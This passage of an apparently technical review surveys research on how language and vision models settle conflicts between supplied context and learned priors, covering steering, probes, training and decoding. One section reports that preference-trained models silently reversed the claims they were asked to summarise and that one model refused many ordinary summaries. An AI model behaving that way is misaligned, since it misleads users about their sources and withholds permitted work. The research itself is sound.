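The toy model also explains why removing both heads fails. The second head uses the first-layer head's output to locate the word it copies. Without that output, the second head goes back to recalling the fact, so removing it as well eliminates the recall that the researcher wanted to restore. Subtracting the second head's saved output cancels the copied word but leaves the recalled fact in place. Real models have hundreds of heads, and the proof relies on simplifications such as linear attention, so it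 shows only that ordinary training can create this arrangement.

### One direction that selects the source

Even if some attention heads favor the context in some cases and learned knowledge in others, a simpler signal elsewhere in the model could still control the choice. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal. Each prompt contained a false statement as context, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to answer only from it. A model passed an item only if it answered correctly under both instructions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task so they could study a model that reliably followed both instructions.

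The two versions of each prompt differed only in the instruction, so swapping internal values between them could trace the instruction's effect. Swapping the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last position was enough to reverse the model's choice of source. However, the answer from the text stayed improbable until after layer 24 of 32. The middle layers therefore seem to determine which source the model uses, and the later layers seem to retrieve the answer.

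The researchers then looked for this choice in the residual stream after layer 16. With the model's weights frozen, they trained a single direction, a vector u of length one, so that swapping only the component along u would also swap the answers. Finally, they deleted the instruction from the prompt and set that component by hand:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c·u

Here h is the residual stream at the last position. The formula replaces the component of h along u with a fixed amount c, which was 6 for the context and −6 for memory, and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

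The fine-tuned model passed 83% of items with this adjustment and no written instruction, compared with 95% with the instruction and no adjustment. The adjustment used the same two numbers for every question, so it could not have supplied the information that a particular false statement named London. The model must have had both answers available, and the adjustment selected between them.

The direction also worked in models without the special fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning did not create it and that it can reveal something about ordinary models. The original instruct model, with no examples in the prompt, passed 73% of items when steered, far more than when it had only the written instruction. In the base model, which has had no instruction tuning, steering with ten examples in the prompt worked even better than in the fine-tuned model, but without examples the base model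 passed no items. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B each had their own direction, which also transferred to versions without the special fine-tuning.

The transfer shows that the ordinary models could already respond to this direction, but it is weaker evidence that they normally use it, because Minder and colleagues trained u to change the output. They do report that models that were better at the task had a larger gap between their own values along u under the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908. The adjustment worked better when the model could copy the answer from the text than when it had to reason from it, as in arithmetic prompts that stated that 5 equals 9 and then asked for (5 + 1)/2.

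### What hidden states reveal about a conflict

Later studies test whether models represent a conflict internally before they answer. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) gave Qwen models statements that agreed or disagreed with their stored knowledge, then compared the resulting hidden states, the vectors that a model computes at each layer. The two groups became easier to tell apart in deeper layers. In the 32-billion-parameter model, a measure of the difference between them (0 for identical distributions) rose from 0.27 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 64, with a dip in between. Adding irrelevant text made the groups harder to tell apart, which suggests one reason models might handle long retrieved documents badly.

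*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) measured how well hidden states separate conflicts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found similar trends in GPT-OSS-20B. The results fit the view that models detect contradictions. But researchers create a conflicting statement by making a familiar one false, so a probe may only be detecting that the statement is unusual. Detecting a contradiction also doesn't determine whether the model follows the context or its learned prior.

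*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tests more specifically whether the right answer can be read from the hidden state when the model gives a wrong one. The model sees a list of arbitrary pairs, such as "lock: balance", followed by filler text, and has to say which word goes with a given item. For GPT-OSS-20B, a probe found the correct word in 73% of the cases where the model answered wrongly. The pairs were random, so these errors were not overrides by a prior. Models can evidently fail to use available information even when no prior competes with it.

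It is tempting to conclude that the information gets lost between the hidden state and the answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Suppose the correct answer Z is 0 or 1, the hidden state contains Z exactly, and the model's scores for the two answers are

score of 0 = 0, score of 1 = Z − 2

The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0. A probe of the hidden state gives the right answer every time the model is wrong. But the scores also contain the right answer, since the second score is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1. The error comes from picking the higher score. In a fully trained Pythia-1.4B, there was no sign that the final hidden state was more informative on errors than the scores.

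Steering shows that the decoded word can at least change the output. *Legible Failures* (2026) pushed the hidden state from the model's chosen word towards the one the probe had found. Accuracy rose by an average of 16.8 percentage points across eight models, but between 3% and 36% of previously correct answers became wrong, depending on the model. Unlike the fixed numbers used by Minder and colleagues, this push points to a particular answer. Because it supplies the answer as well as testing whether the model can use it, it is weaker evidence about what the model would have done with its own information.

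### Steering between picture and prior

Researchers can run a similar test on vision-language models by using a picture in place of a false statement. When Vo and colleagues showed models pictures of five-legged dogs and asked how many legs the dogs had, the models tended to answer four. In experiments with colours, researchers often find the opposite error, in which models follow the picture when they should rely on prior knowledge.

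Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, recoloured some familiar objects in pictures and resized others. They showed three 7-billion-parameter models a blue strawberry, for example, and asked either what colour this strawberry is or what colour most strawberries are. The models answered the first kind of question correctly more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy on the second kind was 84–87% with an ordinary picture but 38–47% with a recoloured one, so the picture often overrode the prior even though the question asked for the prior.

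To steer the model's answers, the researchers recorded the hidden states for both questions about each altered picture and averaged the difference between them over the collection. Adding this average to the middle and later layers moved answers towards the picture, and subtracting it moved them towards memory.

| Direction of steering | Colour answers switched | Size answers switched |
|---|---|---|
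| From prior to picture | 92.5% | 74.6% |
| From picture to prior | 53.4% | 41.7% |

An average over hundreds of objects contains no information about whether this strawberry is blue, so the model must have encoded the colour even when it answered "red". This shows that a visual constraint can be registered and still go unused. The rates may be somewhat optimistic, because they come from the layers that worked best for each model and direction.

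In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B pictures of unusual scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and asked them to complete sentences like "The wolf is howling at the". In LLaVA-NeXT, attention layers tended to favour the answer shown in the picture ("sun"), and feed-forward networks tended to favour the usual answer ("moon"). The attention heads that most favoured the pictured answer gave 61% of their attention to the picture, compared with 29% for those that most favoured the usual answer. Rana's late-layer results for forbidden words show the same division, with attention carrying the constraint and feed-forward networks promoting the prior.

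Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, complicate that division. They tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters on recoloured objects and found that a small group of attention heads, at most 4.8% of the total, was necessary for answering from memory. Removing these heads changed 68% to 96% of the answers from the remembered colour to the one in the picture, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers to questions about the picture itself. Attention can therefore also help produce answers from the prior, at least when the question asks for it.

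Part of this imbalance arises because Lietzow and colleagues chose the heads by comparing two questions about the same picture, which favours heads that respond to the question. When they instead chose heads by comparing two pictures under the same question, removing those heads changed up to 40.6% of answers about the picture. They also analysed only items that the model answered correctly under both questions, so the experiment better explains how a model succeeds in ignoring a picture than why it fails to.

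The two colour studies also seem to disagree about timing. Golovanevsky and colleagues read out an answer after each layer and often saw the remembered colour appear first and the picture's colour replace it later. When Lietzow and colleagues patched internal values between the two questions, visual information took effect in earlier layers than remembered information. The first study measured when an answer becomes readable and the second measured when information starts to influence the output, which can happen at different layers.

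*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) states a stronger conclusion in its title than its patching experiment can support. The paper gave nine models a picture of a blue banana and replaced their internal values at every position with values from a run on a yellow one. Between 60% and 84% of answers changed from the picture's colour to the usual one, while replacing values only at the text positions changed almost none. But replacing the values at every position comes close to showing the model a yellow banana, so "yellow" is a reasonable answer. The experiment is better evidence that colour information is spread across the image positions.

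Colours are also a favourable case for steering because models recognise them easily. Steering wouldn't help a model that miscounts legs, as o4-mini did even after a hint.

### From short answers to other constraints

Most of these experiments ask for one short answer, often a capital or a colour, and small changes in wording can affect the results. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on capitals with 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Rephrasing the question changed the share of answers a model gave from memory by up to 95 percentage points. When a paragraph about plant cells was inserted between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B answered from the text 93% of the time, up from 29%. In other model families, the same paragraph often had the opposite effect.

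Wording may also explain a difference between two of the studies of attention heads. Before any intervention, LLaMA2-7B answered from memory 95.5% of the time when Jin and colleagues put the false capital in a short document, but never did so when Li and colleagues put it in a coherent passage. Maps of memory heads based on these two sets of prompts would therefore describe very different model behavior.

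Findings about where in the network the conflict is settled have held up better. In every model family that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Jin, Minder, Lietzow and their colleagues also place the decisive steps in the middle or later layers. Those layers are therefore a sensible place to look in other models, though the particular heads and directions may well differ.

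Other constraints, such as a changed function signature, have to be applied throughout a program. Steering small Llama models towards invented Python rules changed only a minority of responses. Models that reason at length can restate or reinterpret a constraint many times before answering, so an experiment that changes one position just before a one-word answer can't show where they went wrong.

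There is much less evidence about internal mechanisms for diffusion models. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small image generators from scratch to draw two objects in a stated arrangement. All of them learned to do this almost perfectly, but the mechanism depended on how the text was encoded. With random text encodings, one attention head read the spatial relation and another read the objects' attributes. With T5, a pretrained text encoder, the generator read both from a single text token. A finding about one generator's mechanism may therefore not apply to another.

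These generators followed the spatial instructions, but they had no strong priors to override. The experiment therefore shows how a spatial instruction can affect the image, but not how a prior overrides it. The attention gain in *TOGBench* comes closer to testing this, because giving layout tokens more influence recovered objects that the generator had left out. It did not identify which heads or denoising steps had contributed to the empty background. To find out, researchers could take a pretrained generator that puts an object outside its box, turn off small groups of heads at different denoising steps, and check whether the object moves into the box. If it did, the generator must already have had the information needed to place the object correctly.

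## How training sets the balance

Training produces the attention heads and directions that settle a conflict inside a model. Pretraining teaches the model only to predict the next token, with no rule for when to favor the prompt over memory, so the model comes to rely on whichever source has predicted the text better. Later stages of training shift this balance, sometimes in ways developers did not intend.

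### Why pretraining teaches both reading and recall

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, which let them control everything the models read. The biographies covered 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major. During training, the researchers repeatedly tested three things:

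- whether the model could recall a fact about a person it had read about in training
- whether it could read a fact about an unfamiliar person from a paragraph in the prompt
- which source it followed when the prompt gave a false fact about a familiar person.

In the first set of documents, each fact appeared only once per document. Models trained on this set learned to recall facts but not to read them from the prompt, because nothing earlier in a document helped predict a later fact.

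In the second set, each document had two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. The model still had to recall a person's birth city at the first mention, but it could copy the second from the first. Models trained on these documents learned to read the answer from the text first and to recall it from memory later. When the prompt conflicted with memory, they consistently followed the prompt, even though they gave the remembered answer a probability of 99.8% when asked without it.

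Copying had never failed in those documents. The researchers next replaced 1% of the facts in the earlier paragraphs with random ones, so copying was right only about 99% of the time. Once recall became more accurate than that, the models began answering from memory when it conflicted with the text. But they also began to lose the ability to use facts stated in the text. Even when a question was about an unfamiliar person, their attention moved from the stated fact to the person's name, which they had no stored facts about.

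The last change made some people much more common than others. The researchers used a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common person appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The table shows how accurately the models could still read facts about unfamiliar people at the end of training.

| Facts altered in the earlier paragraph | Everyone equally common | Some people much more common |
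|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

A skewed distribution always includes some people too rare to memorise, so reading the prompt stays useful. When the prompt conflicted with memory, the models shifted towards memory for the most common 5% of people but kept following the prompt for the rarest 5%. Skew without errors did not have this effect, and with an even steeper skew the models failed to learn recall.

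Kim and colleagues describe the combined result as robust use of both sources. This suits questions about the world, but when a user stipulates a fact, the model's prior can override it. The only contradictions in these documents were errors, so the models never had to learn that a contradiction can also be an instruction to follow.

Real models develop in a similar order. Early checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, followed false capitals given in the prompt, but later ones tended to give the real capitals instead, especially in the larger models. Pythia-6.9B could still accurately report the capitals a prompt gave for invented countries, so it hadn't lost the ability to use the prompt. This fits the explanation from the biographies but doesn't confirm it, because nobody varied the repetition, errors or skew in Pythia's training text.

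The researchers warn that removing repetition too aggressively from training data could harm a model's ability to use both sources. But developers can remove exact copies of whole documents and still keep the paraphrases within each document, which taught the biography models to read. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that when exact copies took up 10% of the training compute, a 344-million-parameter model did, in the worst case, only as well as one trained without copies on 67% of the compute.

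### Rare tasks and fading abilities

A skewed distribution may also affect how readily a model adapts to an unusual task. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) treats training data as a mixture of common and rare tasks. The model has to identify the task from a few examples in a prompt and then perform it well.

The shape of the mixture affects how strongly the prior favors ordinary tasks. Suppose a single number identifies each task and ordinary tasks lie near 0. If the tasks follow a standard normal distribution, the prior odds of task 0 over task 5 are about 268,000 to 1. The odds can be far lower under a heavy-tailed distribution, which gives extreme values more weight. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, they are about 87 to 1, so the examples in the prompt need to provide much less evidence for the model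 to infer task 5.

Azizian and Hasan prove that heavier tails also make it harder to generalise from limited training data, because a small sample represents the extreme tasks poorly. Experiments on simulated numerical sequences supported both sides of this trade-off. The results give some reason to keep unusual material in training data, but they don't show how much a language model needs.

A model can also lose its ability to use the context if training goes on for long enough. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a controlled setup. The model first learned from examples in the prompt, then shifted to a hybrid strategy that also relied on what it had stored in its weights. The two strategies shared some internal components, so the hybrid helped the first strategy emerge before replacing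 it. As in the biography experiments, the ability to learn from the prompt lasted when the training data kept it useful, in this case by matching the examples in the context to the one in the query.

### The rise and fall of context reliance

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that instruction tuning at first makes models rely more on the prompt, then undoes much of that gain. The increase was expected, since many instructions come with a document or table to use. They tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three public instruction datasets and tested them every 50 steps. The tests included 500 altered biographies, the familiar sayings from Memo Trap, and 400 questions about invented events, such as an earthquake in 2030 that leads Afghanistan to move its capital to Herat.

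During training on the TULU dataset, Llama2-7B's context reliance rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. On the invented events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Meanwhile, the model's average score on four standard benchmarks kept improving, so a developer who watched only these benchmarks would have had no reason to stop training early. One of the four, SQuAD, tests reading comprehension, but its passages agree with the facts, so a model can do well on it without choosing the passage over its memory.

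The explanation depends on a difference between two kinds of training example. If a passage mentions that Emmy loved playing the violin and the question is what Emmy played, the model needs the passage to answer. If the passage is about Einstein, the model may be able to answer from its earlier training. Goyal and colleagues call the first kind context-critical and the second non-context-critical. Both kinds have the same form, and in both the passage contains the right answer.

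Training changes a model most where its predictions are worst. Let *a* be the share of attention that the model gives to the passage, and suppose the log-odds of the right answer are

Emmy: 10a − 3

Einstein: 4 − 2a

More attention to the passage helps a lot with Emmy but hurts slightly with Einstein, because the model's memory of Einstein is a stronger guide than the passage. Each example's pull on *a* is the probability of a wrong answer times the effect of *a* on the log-odds.

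| Attention to the passage | Right answer about Emmy | Pull towards the passage | Right answer about Einstein | Pull towards memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 8.8 | 98% | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 0.02 | 90% | 0.20 |

At first the Emmy example dominates, and attention moves to the passage. Once the model gets Emmy right, it has almost nothing left to learn from that example, and the Einstein example shifts attention back. The numbers are invented, but Goyal and colleagues prove that the same reversal can happen in a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

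The proof covers two training steps at a suitably chosen learning rate. In the example above, very small steps would make attention level off at about 0.7 instead of rising and then falling, so the reversal requires a step that overshoots. Another result in the paper suggests a second reason attention could fall, which is that training also teaches the model the answers to examples like Emmy's, so it can then answer them from memory. In a long training run, this seems to me a likelier cause of a gradual decline than a single overshoot.

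In Llama2-7B, the measured share of attention going to the passage rose and then fell during training on the Alpaca dataset, which matched the account. Goyal and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from this, because information from the passage spreads to other positions in a deep network.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Context reliance often peaked well before the model had gone through the dataset once, and benchmark scores kept rising afterwards. The decline in context reliance was therefore probably not caused by overfitting, in which a model may start to recite examples it has seen repeatedly.

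To test whether the model had memorised facts during tuning that contradicted the test passages, Goyal and colleagues removed the roughly 5% of Alpaca's examples that mention a country or its capital. The model's reliance on false passages about capitals still rose and then fell, so the shift towards memory extended to facts that the tuning data had not covered.

A shortage of examples with passages doesn't explain the decline either. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include input text, but training on those alone produced the same pattern. So did training on SQuAD, where the passage contains the answer word for word. The decline also persisted when the prompt included an instruction to answer only from the passage, and when training updated all of the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones.

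The most informative control removed the quarter of Alpaca's examples whose answers the model could best predict without the input text. With those examples removed, context reliance barely fell. The same filter on SQuAD eliminated the decline, which is good evidence that examples the model can answer from memory cause it.

Kim and colleagues found that instruction tuning on TULU made two models follow false capitals in the prompt more often. The rate rose from 5.3% to 77.7% for Pythia-6.9B and from 38.9% to 71.6% for OLMo-7B. These figures compare only the start and end of tuning, so they would miss a peak in between. Llama2-7B also finished slightly above where it started in the test with altered biographies, but the gains in Kim and colleagues' test were much larger, perhaps because a false capital in a short prompt is easier to follow than an altered biography.

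### Chat templates and roles

Instruction tuning also introduces a chat template, which uses markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that these markers can make a model worse at using what the user supplies. They tested whether eight open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters could retrieve a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park that was hidden in a long, irrelevant text. They tested each model before and after instruction tuning.

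Most of the tuned models made more errors than their pretrained versions when the prompt used the chat template. Without the template, these models improved, and some did better than the pretrained versions, so tuning had not removed their ability to retrieve the sentence. But the effect was often small. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it.

The template also moved attention from the user's text to the beginning of the assistant's reply. To test whether this mattered, Wang and colleagues increased the attention that selected heads gave to the user's text. Recall in the 13-billion-parameter model rose to 93.8%, which recovered less than half of the loss. The model's score on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, fell slightly from 46.2 to 45.8. The shift in attention is therefore at most part of the explanation.

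The text in this experiment did not contradict anything the model knew, so the model's errors are not clear cases of a prior overriding a constraint. The experiment does suggest why a model might give too little weight to a user's constraint. If the model can answer from memory in many training conversations, it can learn that it often does not need the text marked as the user's.

### Preference training and silent corrections

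Most of this work stops at instruction tuning, but developers usually train models further. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO can greatly increase overrides.

Researchers asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the model agreed with and the other made the opposite claim. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. The table shows how much lower the rate of faithful summaries was, in percentage points, for claims the models disagreed with.

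| Model | After instruction tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

A final stage of reinforcement learning reduced the smaller Tulu model's gap only to 23.2 points and left the larger model's at 31.4.

The failures also became harder to notice. During DPO, the share of Tulu-3 70B's summaries that were faithful fell from 90.9% to 36.3% for documents with unsafe or prejudiced claims. The share that reported the opposite of the source without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. These reversals are strong candidates for override, because the output moved towards the model's learned prior and the model could do the task before DPO.

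Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data penalise faithful summaries of harmful claims, and that this effect generalises to other claims the models treat as false. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a controlled run without safety data, instruction tuning still produced a gap of 8.7 points and DPO added another 11.5.

When asked directly for a summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap of any model, at 32.3 points. But on the unsafe and prejudiced documents, it refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3% of cases. A refusal fails the task, but it doesn't attribute the model's belief to the source. The model almost always adopted the lone false sentences in Jeripity Venkata's test, so results on harmless trivia don't reliably predict how a model will treat sensitive material.

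### Changing what the model trains on

If examples that the model can answer from memory cause the decline, the simplest remedy is to remove them. Goyal and colleagues successfully filtered them out, but benchmark scores were lower than with the full dataset. The filter also requires data that keep the question separate from the supporting text, and many instruction datasets don't.

Another option is to add counterfactual examples, in which the passage contradicts what the model knows. Training on a passage that names Chiang Mai as the capital of Thailand penalises the model for answering from memory. Goyal and colleagues added passages with swapped names to Alpaca, equal to 10% of its size. The model relied notably more on altered biographies but did no better on Memo Trap, so it had not learned to follow the prompt in general. Its SQuAD accuracy also fell from 76% to 62%. Adding only 1%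 to TULU left SQuAD accuracy unchanged but hardly slowed the decline in reliance on context.

They also tried updating only the weights that control where attention goes, so that the model would store fewer new facts. This helped with the invented events but not with the biographies or sayings, and it could lower benchmark scores.

Wang and colleagues kept all the examples and, during training, added a special token to instructions whose answers depended on the user's text. To identify these, they used a small tuned model to measure the attention from each training answer to the user's words, and counted answers above a threshold as context-dependent. Between 10% and 23% of the instructions qualified, depending on the dataset. A user could later add the same token to a request.

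The method raised SQuAD scores in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The largest improvement was in Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT conversations, whose recall of hidden sentences rose from 33.8% to 70.1%. But that model's rating for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, and ratings also fell in two other combinations. When few training examples carry the marker, the model may also learn to imitate the style of those examples.

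More recent methods train on conflicts directly. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* presents a system called ProbeRAG, which splits a passage into separate statements and drops the irrelevant ones. A probe then marks the statements that contradict the model's knowledge. During fine-tuning, the loss includes a penalty for paying too little attention to the marked statements:

total loss = (1 − λ) · prediction loss + λ · average of (1 − attention to marked statements)

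The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Like the weighted loss for small objects in a layout, the penalty gives more influence to a part of the input that ordinary training neglects. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* compares the system with three other training methods. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD and on single-step questions from ConFiQA, a benchmark of passages with false facts.

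| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, ConFiQA | Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD | Qwen3-8B, ConFiQA | Qwen3-8B, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 49.0% | 46.0% | 64.2% | 44.9% |
| Context-DPO | 76.7% | 45.8% | 63.9% | 44.9% |
| ParamMute | 73.2% | 48.5% | 83.7% | 52.1% |
| CANOE | 77.7% | 49.7% | 86.5% | 53.4% |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7% | 53.3% | 94.3% | 55.7% |

None of the methods caused a loss close to the 14 points lost on SQuAD after adding swapped names to Alpaca. But they don't all transfer between models. Context-DPO improved Llama considerably but didn't improve Qwen. ProbeRAG's lead reflects more than training, because GPT-4o splits the passages before the model receives them. Both benchmarks reward answers taken from the passage, so they don't measure whether a model has become worse at requests without one.

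### The cost of training for faithfulness

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took Vicuna-7B, a model already tuned on conversations, and trained it further on question answering and summarisation from supplied texts. Its answers became much more faithful to those texts, but its score for following open-ended instructions fell from 0.79 to 0.49, a drop of 37.9%. Part of the drop came from shorter answers. In a separate check on Alpaca instructions, the score fell by 36.8% overall but by only 22.0% among answers similar in length to the original ones.

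The reverse order had a similar problem. When the researchers trained LLaMA-7B on supplied texts first and on instructions second, faithfulness in summaries and written answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. They had removed examples with supporting text from the instruction data, so the second stage did little to reinforce the use of a source.

Mixing the two kinds of data recovered most of the lost performance. A further step, RESET, generated several answers to each training prompt, scored them for faithfulness and instruction following, and trained the model on the highest-scoring ones.

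| Further training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness in summaries and written answers | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Supplied texts only | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Mixed data | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Mixed data, then RESET with 8,000 examples | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Mixed data, then RESET with 2,000 better examples | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The last row comes close to removing the trade-off, but the comparison gives RESET an advantage. RESET selects training answers with much the same measures that Wu and colleagues use for the final evaluation, so the model may partly have learned to score well on those measures. Gains on datasets left out of training reduce this concern but don't eliminate it.

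*Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found a different drawback. The researchers tuned two copies of each of three models on the same instructions, one with supporting passages and one without. Training with passages raised accuracy on a set of conflict questions from 54.1% to 75.1% for Llama 2 7B, from 60.7% to 72.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 58.2% to 71.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The two copies of Llama 3.1 8B had almost identical average scores on seven general language benchmarks. The drawback was that the copies trained with passages were less accurate when questions came without one.

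Lee and colleagues trained models on answers that contradicted the models' earlier training. Compared with models trained without passages, those trained with passages memorised fewer of the new answers and forgot fewer of the old ones, presumably because they could get each answer from the passage.

The reliance on the supplied source also carried over to pictures. The researchers turned both kinds of model into vision-language models with identical further training. Those built from models trained with passages described pictures more accurately and, on most measures, invented fewer details. The passages contained only text, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to copy from a document.

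An even mix of training examples with and without passages gave the best balance for a single model. Sending requests with a passage to a model trained on passages, and all other requests to a second model, worked better still. This avoids most of the trade-off but requires running two models, and the rule for choosing between them is crude. A request can include a passage and still need facts that the passage lacks, and a constraint such as a forbidden word comes with no passage.

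## Strengthening the constraint during generation

Retraining a model takes time and can weaken its other abilities. Changing how the model turns predictions into output takes less work and keeps the weights fixed. The model makes each prediction twice, with and without the constraint, and the method amplifies the difference. In language models this is a form of contrastive decoding. Image generators use nearly the same formula, called classifier-free guidance.

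For text, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which draws each token from the distribution

p ∝ p(y | x, c)^(1+a) · p(y | x)^(−a)

As before, x is the request and c the constraint, but y is now a single token. Both predictions also depend on the tokens written so far. The number *a* sets the strength, and *a* = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

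An image generator predicts noise instead of a token. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained the generator to make this prediction both with its input, e(c), and without it, e(∅). At each denoising step the two combine as

e(∅) + w · (e(c) − e(∅)) = w · e(c) − (w − 1) · e(∅)

The logarithm of the text formula is (1 + *a*) · log p(y | x, c) − *a* · log p(y | x), apart from a constant. Its coefficients match those in the formula for predicted noise when *w* = 1 + *a*, so *w* = 1 means no amplification and *w* = 2 corresponds to *a* = 1. The two formulas are similar because predicted noise is proportional to the slope of a log-probability. Some papers report *w* and others *w* − 1, so published guidance scales can differ by one.

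### When amplification helps

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The violating token has a probability of 0.9 without the constraint and 0.6 with it, and the compliant token has 0.1 and 0.4. With *a* = 1, their new weights are

violating: 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4

compliant: 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6

The violating token's share is 0.4 / 2.0, or 20%. Greedy decoding, which would have violated the constraint before, now satisfies it.

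In terms of the odds formula, amplification counts the prior once but raises the leakage to a power:

odds of violation = prior odds × leakage^(1+a)

The prior odds of the violating token here are 9 to 1 and the leakage is 1/6, so squaring the leakage reduces the odds from 1.5 to 0.25. But if the constraint has raised the token's probability from 0.90 to 0.95, the leakage is above 1, and squaring it increases the odds further. The table shows both cases and a third in which the constraint has only a slight effect.

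| Violating token without the constraint | With it | Amplified, *a* = 1 | Amplified, *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 85% | 78% | 69% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

Amplification therefore helps only where the constraint already makes the model more likely to comply. It would backfire on prompts where forbidding a word makes it more likely, as happened in about a quarter of the failures Rana studied. Even when the constraint works in the right direction, its effect may be so small that it needs a large *a*, which has side effects.

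### Context-aware decoding in practice

Shi and colleagues tested the method with *a* = 1 on Memo Trap and on Longpre and colleagues' swapped-name passages. To get the prediction without the constraint, they removed the passage or, for Memo Trap, the instruction about the last word. The models they tested included LLaMA-30B, which had not been instruction-tuned, and FLAN-T5, which had.

| Model and test | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding |
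|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B, Memo Trap | 25.8% | 50.6% |
| LLaMA-30B, swapped names | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-30B, original passages | 23.8% | 34.0% |
| FLAN-T5 11B, Memo Trap | 82.0% | 88.7% |
| FLAN-T5 11B, swapped names | 73.0% | 77.1% |
| FLAN-T5 11B, original passages | 85.5% | 82.5% |

LLaMA's gains are large, but its score also rose on the original passages, which contain no artificial conflict, so part of the improvement may come from getting an untuned model to use the passage at all. In the OPT family, the gain on both conflict tests grew with model size, which fits the view that larger models rely more on what they have memorised.

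A fixed strength can reduce accuracy when the passage agrees with the model. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, put 500 questions to Llama3-70B and wrote the model's own answers into the passages. Accuracy on these passages was 88.2% with ordinary decoding and 64.0% with context-aware decoding. Context-aware decoding amplifies the changes a passage makes to the model's probabilities, and even an agreeing passage changes many of them, for instance by making particular wordings more likely.

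AdaCAD sets a new value of *a* for each token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions. The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. Accuracy on the agreeing passages recovered to 86.4%. The next table compares the methods on Llama3-70B before and after instruction tuning.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | Fixed strength, *a* = 1 | AdaCAD |
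|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped names, before tuning | 55.7% | 81.3% | 70.1% |
| Swapped names, after tuning | 59.2% | 66.4% | 60.8% |
| Average of six tests, before tuning | 66.5% | 55.8% | 68.7% |
| Average of six tests, after tuning | 57.8% | 58.0% | 58.8% |

AdaCAD has the best averages but helps less with conflicts. In the two-token example, the divergence between predictions of 90% and 60% is only about 0.09, so AdaCAD would reduce the violating token's probability from 60% to 56%, whereas *a* = 1 would reduce it to 20%. The divergence measures how far the constraint has already moved the prediction, so AdaCAD does little to amplify a constraint that has had little effect.

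Other variants rely on different signals. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) presents COIECD, which changes the calculation where it detects signs of conflict. On the swapped names, COIECD raised the untuned Llama3-70B only to 57.3%. *CoCoA* (2025) combines several measures of conflict and confidence. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) is designed for several retrieved documents at once and treats a document's support for an answer separately from the model's confidence in the next token.

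### Smaller gains after instruction tuning

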